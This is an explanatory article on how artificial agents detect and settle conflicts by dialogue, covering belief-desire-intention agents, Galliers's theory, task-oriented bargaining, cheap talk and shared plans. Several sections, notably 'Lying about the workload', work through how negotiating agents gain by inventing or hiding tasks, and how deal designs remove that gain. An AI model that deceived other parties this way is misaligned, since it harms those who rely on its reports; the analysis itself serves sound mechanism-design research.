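# How artificial agents settle conflicts by discussing their goals and plans

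## What a conflict between agents is, and what talking can change

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that holds information about its surroundings, pursues goals and chooses its own actions. In a definition they thought most researchers would accept, Jennings and Wooldridge stress autonomy, meaning that an agent acts without direct intervention from people and controls its own internal state. When several agents share a road, a warehouse or a power grid, they interfere with one another. A conflict arises when agents' beliefs, plans or goals are incompatible. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how agents might detect conflicts and settle them by exchanging messages. Many agents now in use are language-model agents, whose decisions and messages come from a large language model.

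Artificial agents often come into conflict. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual causes as misaligned goals, competition for shared resources, partial information, divided authority and bad timing. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested agents built on seven different language models, which had to divide up goals without negotiating. The trials produced 8,511 conflicts, of which 98% were over goals and 82% involved just two agents. Agents can settle some conflicts without discussion, by tacit coordination, which means reaching compatible choices without exchanging messages about them. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed on more than 90% of conflicts in the first round. But the results depended heavily on the model, and agents built on two Llama models did worse than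 a simple greedy method that used no language model.

### Beliefs, goals and plans

The standard vocabulary comes from work on systems that had to act while the world changed. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes software for managing air traffic at Sydney airport. The system's beliefs are its information about the likely state of the world, such as the wind, and they can be wrong. Its desires are its objectives, roughly what this field also calls goals, which are states of affairs an agent tries to bring about. Desires may be incompatible. For example, the system may not be able to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while also making the most of the runway. Its intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen, or its plan.

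An invented example shows how each of these can clash. Two delivery agents work from one depot. The pharmacy agent must take a box of medicines to a clinic by 10:00, a ninety-minute round trip. The parcel agent must take forty parcels to an office park by noon, a two-hour round trip. The clinic and the office park are on opposite sides of town, so one trip cannot serve both, and each agent wants a van at 8:00.

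### A clash that rests on a false belief

Suppose the depot has two vans. One came back from the garage last night, but the pharmacy agent's records still list it as under repair. The pharmacy agent therefore expects a conflict over the one van it believes is available. The parcel agent has read the garage's log and expects no conflict.

This is a believed conflict, one that an agent thinks exists given what it knows, whether or not it does. One agent can believe there is a conflict when the other does not. Galliers's doctoral thesis, *A theoretical framework for computer models of cooperative dialogue, acknowledging multi-agent conflict* (1989, submitted September 1988), also treats conflict as subjective, depending on what one agent believes about the other, true or not. A single message can end a believed conflict. The parcel agent reports that the second van is in bay 4, the pharmacy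 agent corrects its records, and both leave at 8:00 without either having given anything up.

The message works only if the pharmacy agent trusts it over its own records. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem for a car that wants to change lanes. Its radar shows the car behind approaching fast, while its lidar, a laser sensor, shows that car approaching slowly. The other car reports that it is fast. If the first car trusts that report more than its own sensors, it can rule out every possibility in which the other car is slow. It then has a safe plan, which is to change lanes once the other car has passed.

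Pooling information is often hard, even for agents that share a goal. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that shared one reward but each saw only part of the situation, so they had to talk to reach a joint decision. In one task, a pair of agents designed a menu from partial descriptions, in ordinary language, of what the guests liked. Two copies of GPT-5.1 earned 56% of the maximum reward, and only 60% of their menus were feasible. One copy that received all the information earned 91%. When the information came as numbers, the gap almost closed, with the pair earning 96% and the single copy 97%. The model is now a year old and the researchers had switched off its internal reasoning, so current agents may well do better.

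### Plans that clash while the goals fit

If the second van stays in the garage, the depot has only one van, and both agents plan to take it at 8:00. This conflict is genuine, and correcting either agent's records will not remove it. But only the plans conflict, and both goals can still be met. The pharmacy run ends at 9:30, and a parcel run that starts then ends at 11:30, half an hour before its deadline.

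The agents need a proposal, which is an action or belief that one agent offers for joint acceptance. The parcel agent might offer to leave at 9:30 if the pharmacy agent goes first. *Collaborative Response Generation in Planning Dialogues* (Chu-Carroll and Carberry, 1998) treats every utterance in a planning conversation as a proposal, and nothing in it counts as shared until the other participant accepts it. The shared plan consists of the actions and supporting beliefs that all the agents have accepted.

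A proposal about the future also needs commitments, which are promises about future action that another agent relies on. Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues (1999), in *Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems*, use four sorts: to do a task, to finish it by a deadline, not to start it before a given time, and not to do it at all during some interval. The second and third settle the morning's conflict over the van, with the pharmacy agent promising to have it back by 9:30 and the parcel agent promising not to take it earlier. At 8:00 the parcel agent has no way to check the promise about 9:30, although it could check a report about the garage by looking in bay 4.

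Settling one conflict can also create another. If the parcel agent has already told a third agent that it will unload a lorry at 11:00, agreeing to wait breaks that promise. To handle this, Wagner and colleagues measure how much each commitment changes the agent's overall results, so that the agent can see which promise would harm those results more if kept. They also point out that agents can settle some of these conflicts without talking, by following a convention such as giving way to whoever comes from the right.

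### Goals that cannot both be met

Finally, suppose the office park announces that its loading dock closes at 10:00 today. The parcels now need the van from 8:00 to 10:00. If the medicines go first, the parcels arrive after the dock has closed, and if the parcels go first, the clinic goes without its medicines. This case meets Damm and colleagues' test for a conflict between two fully informed agents: each could reach its goals if the other did as it asked, but no course of action reaches the goals of both.

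Neither more facts about the vans nor a better timetable will help here. At this point, Wagner and colleagues have agents move from discussing how to carry out their tasks to discussing which tasks to pursue. A message can still help by giving an agent a reason to drop or weaken its goal. For example, the parcel agent may learn that a patient needs the medicines this morning, while its own parcels hold office chairs that could be delivered tomorrow. Galliers insists that an autonomous agent adopts another agent's goal only if, all things considered, it prefers to, and that hearing about the goal is not enough.

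These three situations can look identical to the agents, since each begins with an agent that wants a van and thinks it cannot have one. If the agents start by arguing over whose delivery matters more, one of them may needlessly give up its morning while a second van is available in bay 4. That is a good reason to compare facts first and discuss sacrifices last, the order Damm and colleagues follow. They acknowledge that every step requires an agent to reveal more about itself or to accept limits on what it may do.

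The effect of talking also depends on the listener's design. Rao and Georgeff distinguish agents by how stubbornly they hold to a plan. Some refuse any change to their beliefs or desires that would conflict with the plan, so no message will make them drop it. Others accept new beliefs and drop the plan when the facts count against it, so news of the second van would influence them but an appeal on behalf of the patient would not. Only agents that also allow their desires to change can respond to both.

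### Resolving a conflict and managing it

Galliers distinguished resolving a conflict from managing it. Resolving it means "changing someone's mind", which ends the conflict. Managing it means choosing the best action while the conflict remains. Talk matters so much in her account because it is how agents change minds.

Her example, borrowed from earlier work on intention, is a household robot called Willie. Willie is ironing when its owner, Fred, wants a beer fetched. If Willie ignored him and carried on ironing, Fred would keep asking and the conflict would remain. Instead, Willie replies that if it has to fetch the beer now, Fred will have to iron his own shirt. If Fred decides he would rather have the ironing done, the two want the same thing again.

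In the depot, a standing rule that medicines always go first would manage the conflict over goals. The parcel agent would still want the van at 8:00 but would not get it. Poudel and colleagues report a similar case involving two language-model agents on a simulated power network. One wanted to cut costs, which at the time meant running diesel generators and draining batteries. The other wanted to save fuel and charge the batteries for emergencies. In one trial, a fixed procedure prompted both to move towards a weighted average of their requests. Both did, but after ten rounds one still asked to drain the batteries and the other to charge them. The procedure then imposed its latest average on the network, although neither agent had accepted it.

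Managing a conflict can be a reasonable choice. Galliers contrasted her approach with that of Jeffrey Rosenschein, who had used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to find an agent's best action in a conflict. She considered both approaches valid. Sometimes no amount of negotiation produces agreement, sometimes the agents cannot communicate, and working out an answer alone can take less effort than discussing it. A rule may be all the depot needs for a clash that happens once, but changing an agent's mind is worth more effort if the same two agents clash every morning.

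The line between the two is not entirely sharp. In Galliers's own formal definition, a conflict also ends when an agent stops trying to change the other's mind, even if they still disagree. A parcel agent that gives up asking would no longer be in conflict, even though neither agent had persuaded the other.

### Collaborative negotiation and bargaining

One way agents can settle a conflict by talking is collaborative negotiation, in which they honestly discuss which plan is best for the group. Chu-Carroll and Carberry add that such agents do not insist on winning. According to *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation* (1995), an agent that disagrees with another's belief should weigh the evidence and adopt the belief if the evidence is convincing. Otherwise, if the point matters to the task, it should explain why it is keeping its own belief.

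Bargaining is an exchange of offers in which each agent seeks the best outcome for its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Poudel and colleagues built agents that each pursue their own objective, keep it private, and compromise because the process rewards compromise. In one trial, the two power-network agents exchanged offers directly and agreed after five rounds to use no diesel and draw modestly on the batteries.

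How the pharmacy and parcel agents settle their conflict over the van depends on who owns the deliveries. If one company runs both agents, they can compare how much harm each delay would do and send the van where it does the most good, even if the parcels arrive late. If two companies share the van, the pharmacy agent might offer Thursday's slot in exchange for today's. The parcel agent might ask for Friday's as well, and neither would reveal the most it was willing to give.

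Sincerity matters in both collaborative negotiation and bargaining, but in different ways. Galliers distinguishes whether a statement is true from whether it reveals or conceals what the speaker has in mind. Collaborative negotiation requires both truth and openness. Chu-Carroll and Carberry rule out false information, misleading presentation and holding facts back for later use. If the parcel agent claims that the dock closes at 10:00 when it closes at noon, the two agents will work out the best plan for the wrong closing time, and the clinic may suffer. A bargainer may keep its limits to itself, but it does damage by making offers it does not honour. Once the promised Thursday slot fails to appear, its next offer will get it nothing in return. Galliers does not assume that agents are sincere, but her agents take statements as truthful unless they have reason to suspect otherwise.

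### What any method has to supply

Any method for settling conflicts by talking needs a way to detect the conflict, a way to choose what to say, and a reason to rely on the reply.

Conflict detection has had the least attention. Campos, Martinho and Paiva (2013) observed in *Conflict Inside Out* that researchers had written a lot about resolving conflicts between agents but little about how an agent recognizes that it is in one. At the depot, the pharmacy agent detected a conflict that didn't exist, while two agents that never compare their plans will miss a real one until both try to use the same van at 8:00.

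An agent has to match its message to the kind of conflict. Showing the garage's log doesn't help when the problem is a closing dock, and appealing for the patient is pointless when there is a second van. An agent often cannot tell at first which situation it is in, and then the most useful message may be a question. In Chu-Carroll and Carberry's work, an agent that lacks the information to judge a proposal asks for more before accepting or rejecting it. If it rejects the proposal, it still has to decide which of several disagreements to take up and what evidence to offer.

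An agent can have several reasons to rely on another's reply. Agents with a shared goal have little to gain from misleading each other, and an agent may be able to check a factual claim. For promises, Wagner and colleagues suggest a penalty for backing out, so that a pharmacy agent tempted to keep the van until 11:00 would do better to return it at 9:30 as promised.

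## The 1980s and early 1990s: persuading or bargaining

Early researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, as the study of groups of artificial agents was then called, mostly assumed that the agents would help one another. One team designed the whole system, and all the agents worked on parts of the same problem. They could interfere with each other, but only because no agent could see everything the others were doing.

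Partial global planning, which Edmund Durfee and Victor Lesser introduced in 1987, dealt with clashes of this sort. They tried it on a simulated network of sensor stations that tracked vehicles. Each station planned which signals to analyse next and sent the others a summary of that plan, listing the main steps, their order and roughly when it expected each result. A station that received a summary compared it with its own plan. If both plans concerned the same vehicle, the station merged them into a partial global plan, "partial" because it covered only the stations involved. The merged plan could show that two stations were about to analyse the same stretch of road, or that one was waiting for a result the other had left until last. The stations then reordered their work or passed some of it to other stations, and sent new summaries when their plans changed substantially.

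Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, note that conflict in this line of work was only superficial. Some of these systems did negotiate, but nobody had to ask why an agent would agree to help. The survey *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making* describes one by Moehlman and Lesser in which each agent had its own important constraints and negotiated to find a feasible plan.

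*Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985), by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth, dropped the assumption that agents are benevolent and let agents with different goals exchange binding promises before they acted. Three years later, Galliers objected to the assumption for a different reason. She took most of her logic from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who had defined a helpful agent as one that adopts another agent's goal when it learns of it, unless it already has a contrary goal. Suppose, she wrote, that the household robot Willie is on its way to fetch Fred's beer when Sally calls for help from the bathroom, where she may be drowning. By this definition, Willie carries on to the fridge because it already has a goal that rules out going to Sally. Such agents are too eager to help when they have no contrary goal, and nobody can persuade them to give up a goal they already have.

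### Conflict as a pattern of beliefs and goals

Galliers wanted agents that could recognise a conflict and work out what would end it. She therefore defined conflict entirely by what an agent believes and wants. For a conflict over goals, between an agent x and an agent y about some state of affairs p, one version of her definition is:

GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ BEL(x, GOAL(y, ◇¬p)) ∧ P-R-GOAL(x, GOAL(y, ◇p), q)

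The symbol ◇ means "eventually", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The formula means that x wants p to come about, believes that y wants the opposite, and is committed to getting y to want p as well. P-R-GOAL stands for a persistent, relativised goal. An agent gives up such a goal only if it achieves the goal, comes to think the goal impossible, or no longer has its reason for the goal (q in the formula). In the depot, p might be "the parcel agent has the van at 8:00" and q might be the parcel agent's noon deadline.

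A conflict over beliefs has the same structure. Agent x believes p, thinks that agent y believes the opposite, and is committed to changing y's belief. Galliers adds a version of each kind of conflict in which both agents know they disagree and at least one is committed to changing the other's mind.

The commitment to change the other agent's mind separates conflict from difference. If x believes that y disagrees but does not want to do anything about it, x is indifferent. In cooperation, x recognises y's goal, prefers that outcome itself, and commits to it partly because y wants it. If y drops the goal, x may drop it too. Two agents with the same goal who take no account of each other are therefore not cooperating, even if their actions fit together. One agent can also be in conflict with another that thinks they are cooperating, as Iago is with Othello.

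These definitions also show what the agents can try to change. The parcel agent can try to alter the pharmacy agent's goal, or the pharmacy agent can challenge q by showing that the office park will accept parcels until three. One weakness is that "eventually p" and "eventually not p" can both come true at different times. Unless p mentions a time, as it does in the van example, the formula treats some differences that a timetable would settle as conflicts over goals.

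Galliers also argued that conflict is good for cooperation. She drew on the sociologist Lewis Coser, who held that conflict pushes groups to revise their rules as conditions change, and that rigid groups that suppress it lose a useful warning and risk a worse breakdown later. Her evidence came from studies of people, with some support from biology. Part of it doesn't apply to artificial agents, since a delivery agent does not store up resentment, but the point about warnings still applies. If the parcel agent always gives way without comment, nobody at the depot learns that its deadlines have become impossible to meet.

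### When an agent changes its mind

Talk can end a conflict only if agents sometimes drop a belief or goal they already have. Galliers set out when they should. The hearer must first recognise what the speaker wants it to believe or do. It accepts a proposed belief if it has evidence that the speaker knows the belief to be true. Without such evidence, or when the proposal is a goal, the hearer follows its own preference, even if that means giving up an earlier belief or goal. Under these rules, Willie can abandon the beer and go to Sally because it prefers helping a person in trouble to finishing a chore.

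In Galliers's account, an agent prefers whichever belief fits best with its other beliefs and goals, giving more weight to the important ones. New information can therefore reverse a preference without the speaker arguing directly against the old belief. But the rule also allows wishful thinking, since an agent could accept a claim because it suited its goals.

The hearer also asks whether the speaker could have expected the message to work. Galliers calls a message a good strategy if the speaker wants its effect, expects to get it, and expects the hearer's response to be welcome too. Her example is a visitor who gets up to leave and hears the hostess ask, "Do you have to leave so soon?" A visitor who took this as a sincere request, and had nowhere else to be, would sit down again. But if the hostess knows that the visitor has never stayed on such occasions, she probably didn't expect the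 request to succeed, and was more likely trying to seem hospitable. In principle this reasoning never ends, because each side can consider what the other expects it to expect. Galliers suggests stopping after a few steps because going further isn't worth the effort.

Speakers have choices as well. For Galliers, honesty belongs to individual utterances, so the same agent can be truthful in one sentence and lie in the next. She sorts utterances in two ways:

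- An utterance is *veracious* if the speaker believes what it is trying to get the hearer to believe, and *mendacious* if the speaker believes the opposite.
- It is *revealing* if the speaker wants the hearer to form a view of what the speaker really believes, and *concealing* if the speaker expects the hearer to form none. Silence can conceal.

Irony is untruthful, like an ordinary lie, but it reveals what the speaker thinks instead of concealing it. For example, a guest who praises a terrible meal in a certain tone wants the others to know the guest's real opinion.

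### The electricians and Othello

Galliers tested the theory on two existing dialogues. One was the transcript of a real negotiation between three electricians and their factory's managers. The managers wanted electricians on call for breakdowns on bank holidays, and they wanted to use their own staff. The electricians refused, even when offered extra money or time off in lieu.

In her analysis, each side tries to find out why the other holds its position and then tries to remove the reason. The managers first guess, wrongly, that the electricians want more money. The electricians suggest that the factory could call somebody else, which would undermine the managers' belief that only these men can do the job. Eventually the electricians explain that they want to go out on holidays, and that being on call means sitting at home. The managers reply that nobody has been called out over Christmas.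 When this fails, they say that the electricians have left them with a problem they cannot solve, and they propose hiring a new man to cover every holiday. The electricians call that unfair to him. By the end the electricians admit that the factory's problem is on their consciences, and both sides agree that the factory will hire two more men and that each of the five will cover one bank holiday a year.

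Galliers concludes that the managers persuaded the electricians that being on call was compatible with going out. But a good part of what she analyses as a change of mind seems to have been a trade, in which the electricians gave up one holiday each instead of all of them and the managers agreed to pay two more wages. Still, the managers would have kept offering the wrong thing if they had never learned why the electricians objected. Disclosing such reasons is the central step in interest-based negotiation.

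The other dialogue was the scene in Shakespeare's *Othello* in which Iago begins to convince Othello that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful. Iago wants revenge, partly because Othello has promoted Cassio over him. Othello loves Desdemona and does not want to believe the story, so a direct accusation might fail. Iago instead starts by asking, as if innocently, whether Cassio knew of the courtship. He then hints, hesitates, reminds Othello that Desdemona deceived her father, and keeps stressing his own affection and honesty. He wants Othello to find that he cannot believe both that Iago is honest and that Desdemona is faithful, and to choose to believe Iago. Later he uses a handkerchief as false evidence. Only Iago knows there is a conflict, so Othello has no reason to look for a motive in his friend's remarks.

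The two dialogues show that Galliers's vocabulary can describe, line by line, both an honest settlement and a successful deception. They are weak evidence that agents built on the theory would behave this way, because Galliers supplied the beliefs, goals and preferences herself, knowing how each conversation ended. She had also used the examples to develop the theory, and says that *Othello* strongly influenced her account of strategy, so they are hardly an independent check.

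Galliers didn't write a program because software for reasoning in logics like hers was still a research problem, and she thought a program's success would depend too much on technical details unrelated to the theory. But a program would also have had to work out its own preferences, and the theory lacks a method for this. Galliers tried to define how an agent calculates what it prefers, found it very difficult, and in the end gave her agents a set of preferences.

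### Bargaining over who does what

In their 1996 article, which builds on papers they had published since 1989, Zlotkin and Rosenschein instead imagined the designers as representatives of rival companies who meet to agree on rules for their agents' negotiations. No company can control how the others program their agents, so the rules have to make good behaviour the best choice for each individual agent.

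They worked out the theory most fully for what they call task oriented domains, in which every agent could finish its own jobs alone but might save effort by swapping some. Suppose both of the depot's vans are running, and the pharmacy agent and the parcel agent each have one delivery for a school 1 km up the north road and another for a hotel 2 km down the south road. Without a swap, each would drive 6 km to visit both and return. If they swap packages before leaving, each place needs only one visit.

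A *deal* is a division of all the jobs between the agents. What an agent gains from a deal, its utility, is the cost of doing its original jobs alone minus the cost of its share under the deal. If the agents fail to agree, each does its own jobs and gains nothing, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the conflict deal. The *negotiation set* contains the deals that leave neither agent worse off than this and that nobody could improve for one agent without harming the other. Here it has four members:

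| Deal | Pharmacy agent saves | Parcel agent saves |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel agent visits both places | 6 km | 0 km |
| Pharmacy agent visits the school, parcel agent the hotel | 4 km | 2 km |
| Pharmacy agent visits the hotel, parcel agent the school | 2 km | 4 km |
| Pharmacy agent visits both places | 0 km | 6 km |

To choose among them, the agents can use the monotonic concession protocol. In each round, both make an offer at the same time, and neither may ask for more than it did before. They agree when one agent's offer gives the other at least as much as the other's own offer would. If both offers meet this condition in the same round, the agents toss a coin to choose between them. If neither agent concedes in a round, the negotiation ends with the conflict deal.

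The protocol leaves open which agent should concede, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the economist Frederik Zeuthen's rule that the agent with more to lose from a breakdown concedes. An agent's willingness to risk a breakdown is what it would lose by accepting the other's offer instead of its own, divided by what its own offer would give it. The agent with the lower figure concedes, and if the figures are equal, both do.

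At the depot, each agent first asks the other to do everything. Each would save 6 km under its own offer and nothing under the other's, so both have a risk figure of 6/6, or 1, and both concede. Each then offers to visit the school if the other takes the hotel. Accepting the other's offer would cut an agent's saving from 4 km to 2, so both figures are 2/4, and both concede again. Now each offers to take the hotel, which is more than the other is now asking for. They toss a coin, and each saves 3 km on average.

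Agents that follow this strategy reach a deal with the largest possible product of the two savings, here 4 × 2 = 8. The mathematician John Nash had shown that maximising this product is the only rule that meets certain fairness conditions, such as treating the two sides alike when their situations are alike.

### Lying about the workload

So far each agent has known the other's deliveries. If it has to rely on what the other reports, the other can gain by lying. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples of this match the depot's road layout exactly.

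Suppose the pharmacy agent invents a delivery to a farm 3 km beyond the school, making its declared route 12 km. The parcel agent would never agree to drive to the farm, since that trip alone is longer than its whole original route. If the pharmacy agent has to go there anyway, it passes the school on the way, so the obvious deal sends the parcel agent to the hotel. Zeuthen's rule produces this deal in one step. The pharmacy agent offers the deal, which appears to save it 4 km, while the parcel agent asks it to do everything, which would save it nothing. Its risk figure is therefore 4/4. The parcel agent would save 6 km under its own offer and 2 km under the other, so its figure is 4/6, which is lower, and it concedes. The pharmacy agent then drives only to the school and saves 4 km instead of an average of 3, and the parcel agent cannot tell that the farm delivery was invented.

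An agent can also gain by hiding a delivery. If the pharmacy agent mentions only the hotel, it appears to have just 4 km to drive. The deal with the largest product now sends the pharmacy agent to the school and the parcel agent to the hotel, so each appears to save 2 km. The pharmacy agent drops off its hidden package while at the school, and again actually saves 4 km.

Both gains disappear if the agents use an *all-or-nothing deal*, in which one agent makes every delivery and the other stays at the depot. A weighted coin decides which agent drives. The agents set the odds so that their expected savings, based on what they declared, are equal. Honest agents use a fair coin and save 3 km each on average. If the pharmacy agent invents the farm, its declared load is so large that it must accept a 3/4 chance of doing the whole round, and its real average saving falls to 1.5 km. If it hides the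 school, that chance drops to 1/3, but whenever the other agent does the round, the pharmacy agent still has to drive to the school in secret. Its average saving is then about 2.7 km, still less than if it had been honest.

Whether this works everywhere depends on how costs add up. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish domains by three conditions on the cost c of a set of jobs, each stricter than the one before:

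- *Subadditive*: doing two sets of jobs together never costs more than doing them separately, or c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y). Delivery rounds that return to the depot always meet this condition.
- *Concave*: extra jobs never add more cost to a large set than to a smaller set contained within it. If X is part of Y, then c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X). Delivery rounds meet this condition if the roads branch but never form a loop.
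- *Modular*: only the overlap saves anything, so c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y). Sending faxes is an example, because each number costs the same to dial whatever else is on the list.

They also separate inventions into *phantoms*, which the agent could not produce if asked, and *decoys*, which it could, such as a real envelope addressed to the farm. A *mixed deal* is any division of the jobs in which a weighted coin decides who gets which share. With two agents, these are the lies that can pay:

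| Type of deal | Subadditive | Concave | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed division of jobs | Hiding, phantoms, decoys | Hiding, phantoms, decoys | Hiding |
| Mixed deal | Hiding, decoys | Hiding | Hiding |
| All-or-nothing deal | Decoys | None | None |

In the subadditive column, phantoms are ruled out in the lower two rows only if a liar who is caught faces a large enough penalty. The result that no lie benefits the liar in concave domains with all-or-nothing deals comes from *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation*, which the pair published in 1993.

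Decoys still work where roads form loops. In one example, an agent adds a false stop on a route it would drive anyway. Its own declared distance stays at 6 km, but the combined round appears to grow from 7 km to 9 km because the shortest combined route would otherwise bypass that stop. The liar's average saving rises from 1.5 km to 1.72 km, while the other agent's falls from 1.5 km to 0.5 km. Most of the other agent's loss is wasted on trips to deliver an empty envelope. The liar doesn't need to know the other agent's deliveries, only that its own round is longer.

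These are proofs, so they hold for any pair of agents that meets their assumptions, however cleverly the agents are programmed. But the assumptions are demanding, since each agent must know the cost of every route, honour the deal, and care only about average savings. A company with one small van may not be able to deliver every package in the city if a coin toss assigns them all to it. And in a task oriented domain the agents' goals never clash, because each could finish its work alone.

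Zlotkin and Rosenschein also studied agents whose goals clash. They proposed deals in which such agents work together up to a point, then toss a coin to decide whose goal to fulfil. In Galliers's terms, this manages the conflict, since the loser still wants what it wanted before the toss. Honesty is also harder to guarantee when goals clash. In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991) analysed agents that rearrange blocks and found that an agent can sometimes benefit from lying.

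### When messages cost nothing

All-or-nothing deals discourage exaggeration because an agent that claims more work than it has is more likely to end up doing all the work. Many messages carry no such risk. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that bind nobody and that cannot be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such messages can convey when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things.

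Suppose the two companies again share one van. The parcel agent is about to leave with it, but can take the medicines along if it waits for them. Only the pharmacy agent knows how long they will take to pack, and any time from 0 to 60 minutes is equally likely. The parcel agent wants to wait exactly that long, while the pharmacy agent wants it to wait 6 minutes longer, as a margin for error. Each agent's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual wait and the wait it wants.

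An exact report won't work. If the parcel agent believed it, the pharmacy agent would add 6 minutes. The parcel agent would learn to subtract them, the pharmacy agent would add more, and the figure would become meaningless. But a vague report can work. Suppose the pharmacy agent reports only whether packing will take less or more than 18 minutes, and the parcel agent then waits 9 minutes or 39, the middle of each range. If packing takes exactly 18 minutes, the pharmacy agent would like a wait of 24, which is 15 minutes from either option. If packing takes less time, it prefers the shorter wait, and if packing takes more, it prefers the longer one, so it has no reason to lie.

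The closer the two agents' interests are, the more detail one can credibly convey to the other. If the pharmacy agent wants a margin of only 3 minutes, it can credibly distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at 8 and 28 minutes. If it wants 15 minutes or more, its messages are useless, and the parcel agent should wait half an hour whatever it hears. In general, when the unknown quantity is scaled from 0 to 1 and the two agents' ideal choices differ by b, N distinct messages can work only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

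This is an upper limit, because even agents with similar interests may fail to settle on a shared meaning and ignore each other. But the limit applies only when reports can't be checked and false ones have no consequences. If the parcel agent can look into the packing room, or remembers last week's false report and stops waiting, the pharmacy agent has a reason to be accurate. Galliers also relied on repeated dealings, citing Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which the winning strategy simply returned cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection. Her agents trust others by default, which is sensible among agents that expect to meet again but risky with a stranger who has different goals.

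### What each approach leaves out

Galliers credited Rosenschein with showing that conflict occurs throughout ordinary cooperation, but she wanted agents that could resolve conflicts, not only manage them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein acknowledge the same limit in their work, which assumes that goals stay fixed throughout a negotiation. They contrast this with Katia Sycara's work on how negotiating agents get each other to change goals. A bargaining agent in the electricians' dispute could have assigned a value to each holiday and looked for a better division, but it could not have used the remark that being on call means sitting at home, or the managers' appeal to conscience.

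Zlotkin and Rosenschein complained that existing methods generally relied on the goodwill of individual agents. They also observed that logical theories of belief and intention, such as Cohen and Levesque's, concentrate on how to design a single agent. Galliers gave her agents the means to suspect a lie, but she offered no rules that would put a company at a disadvantage for building an agent that deceives others.

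The bargaining school could promise such rules because it had reduced an agent's concerns to a number, such as kilometres saved. Galliers doubted that such numbers were usually available. She quoted John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two founders of logical artificial intelligence, who had warned that people do not ordinarily have the information to assign probabilities to their beliefs. Her agents therefore either expect a message to succeed or don't, and she left it to later research to let them judge which of two arguments is more likely to work.

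## The 1990s: dialogue as joint planning

Galliers's theory could only explain a conversation after it had happened, but researchers who wanted programs to advise people in ordinary language needed a program that could work out how to respond to a proposal it disagreed with. During the 1990s they came to treat a conversation about a task as a way of building a plan. Each remark proposes part of the plan, or accepts or objects to a part already proposed. A disagreement is therefore about a particular part, and the program can look for the remark most likely to settle it.

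### From one agent's plan to a shared plan

Earlier programs interpreted a remark by working out the speaker's plan. A traveller who asks when the Montreal train leaves probably means to catch it, so a helpful program also gives the platform. The plan is the traveller's, and the program only recognises it. Lochbaum (1990), working with Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner, criticised such models for assuming a master and a slave who both know everything. One of their sample conversations doesn't fit these assumptions, because the two speakers form a plan that neither had when they started talking. A manager and a colleague are discussing a replacement on a computer network. The manager says they must first divert the traffic and asks which nodes could take it. The colleague puts up a diagram and suggests node 41, the manager agrees, and they decide to go ahead.

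Grosz and Sidner called the result a SharedPlan. They started from Martha Pollack's account of a single agent's plan, in which the agent believes that certain actions would accomplish the task and that it can perform them, and intends both to perform them and to accomplish the task by doing so. For two agents, Grosz and Sidner divided the actions between the agents and made the beliefs mutual, so that each agent holds them and knows that the other does too. If the depot's two agents have a SharedPlan for one van, the pharmacy agent intends to make the 8:00 run, the parcel agent intends to make the 9:30 run, and each believes this will meet both deadlines and knows that the other believes it too.

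Grosz and Sidner's *Plans for Discourse* describes SharedPlans for simultaneous actions, for separate actions that together achieve the goal, and for actions in sequence, like the two van runs. It also describes a SharedPlan for cases where two agents talk but only one acts, as when an adviser helps a student choose courses.

Under this definition, a plan is incomplete until the agents hold all the required beliefs and intentions, and a remark can supply one that is missing. The manager asks about nodes because nobody can divert the traffic without that information. Lochbaum's *A Collaborative Planning Model of Intentional Structure* (1998) used the same idea to let a program decide whether a new utterance starts a new part of the conversation, continues the current part or completes it.

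In 1996 Grosz and Sarit Kraus extended the model to larger groups and to tasks with parts that need several agents. Each agent intends to do its own actions and also intends that the others' actions and the whole activity succeed. A parcel agent with these intentions would not park where it blocked the pharmacy agent's van. But Chu-Carroll and Carberry point out that agents in this model avoid adopting conflicting intentions rather than trying to resolve the conflict.

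James Allen had meanwhile described how a piece of a plan becomes shared. His 1991 model sorts pieces of a plan into six categories, including private to one agent, proposed but not yet acknowledged, acknowledged but not yet accepted, and shared. Separating acknowledgement from acceptance keeps agents from mistaking one for the other. If the pharmacy agent replies "You want the van at 9:30", it shows that it received the proposal, but the parcel agent shouldn't count on the van yet.

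Sidner (1994), in *An Artificial Discourse Language for Collaborative Negotiation*, treats negotiation as a normal part of working together, because even agents with a common goal have to agree on the actions and beliefs needed to reach it. She represents their dialogue in an artificial language with messages for proposing, accepting, rejecting and counterproposing. Each message updates a record of which beliefs are still open, which the agents have rejected, and which they hold individually or mutually, so an observer can tell exactly where a disagreement stands. Sidner did not intend the language to specify how an agent should detect a conflict or what it should say about it.

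### How much an agent should say

A common rule for programs that generated dialogue was to leave out anything the listener already knew or could infer. Walker, in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue* (1996), found that people often break this rule. In 55 conversations from a radio programme about personal finance, about 12% of utterances repeated or spelled out something already available to the listener. In one conversation, the host advised a caller to spread out some savings certificates. After a 14-utterance digression about retirement, the host repeated the advice and reminded the caller that all the certificates ran for six months. The caller knew that, but needed it in mind to see why the host disliked the arrangement.

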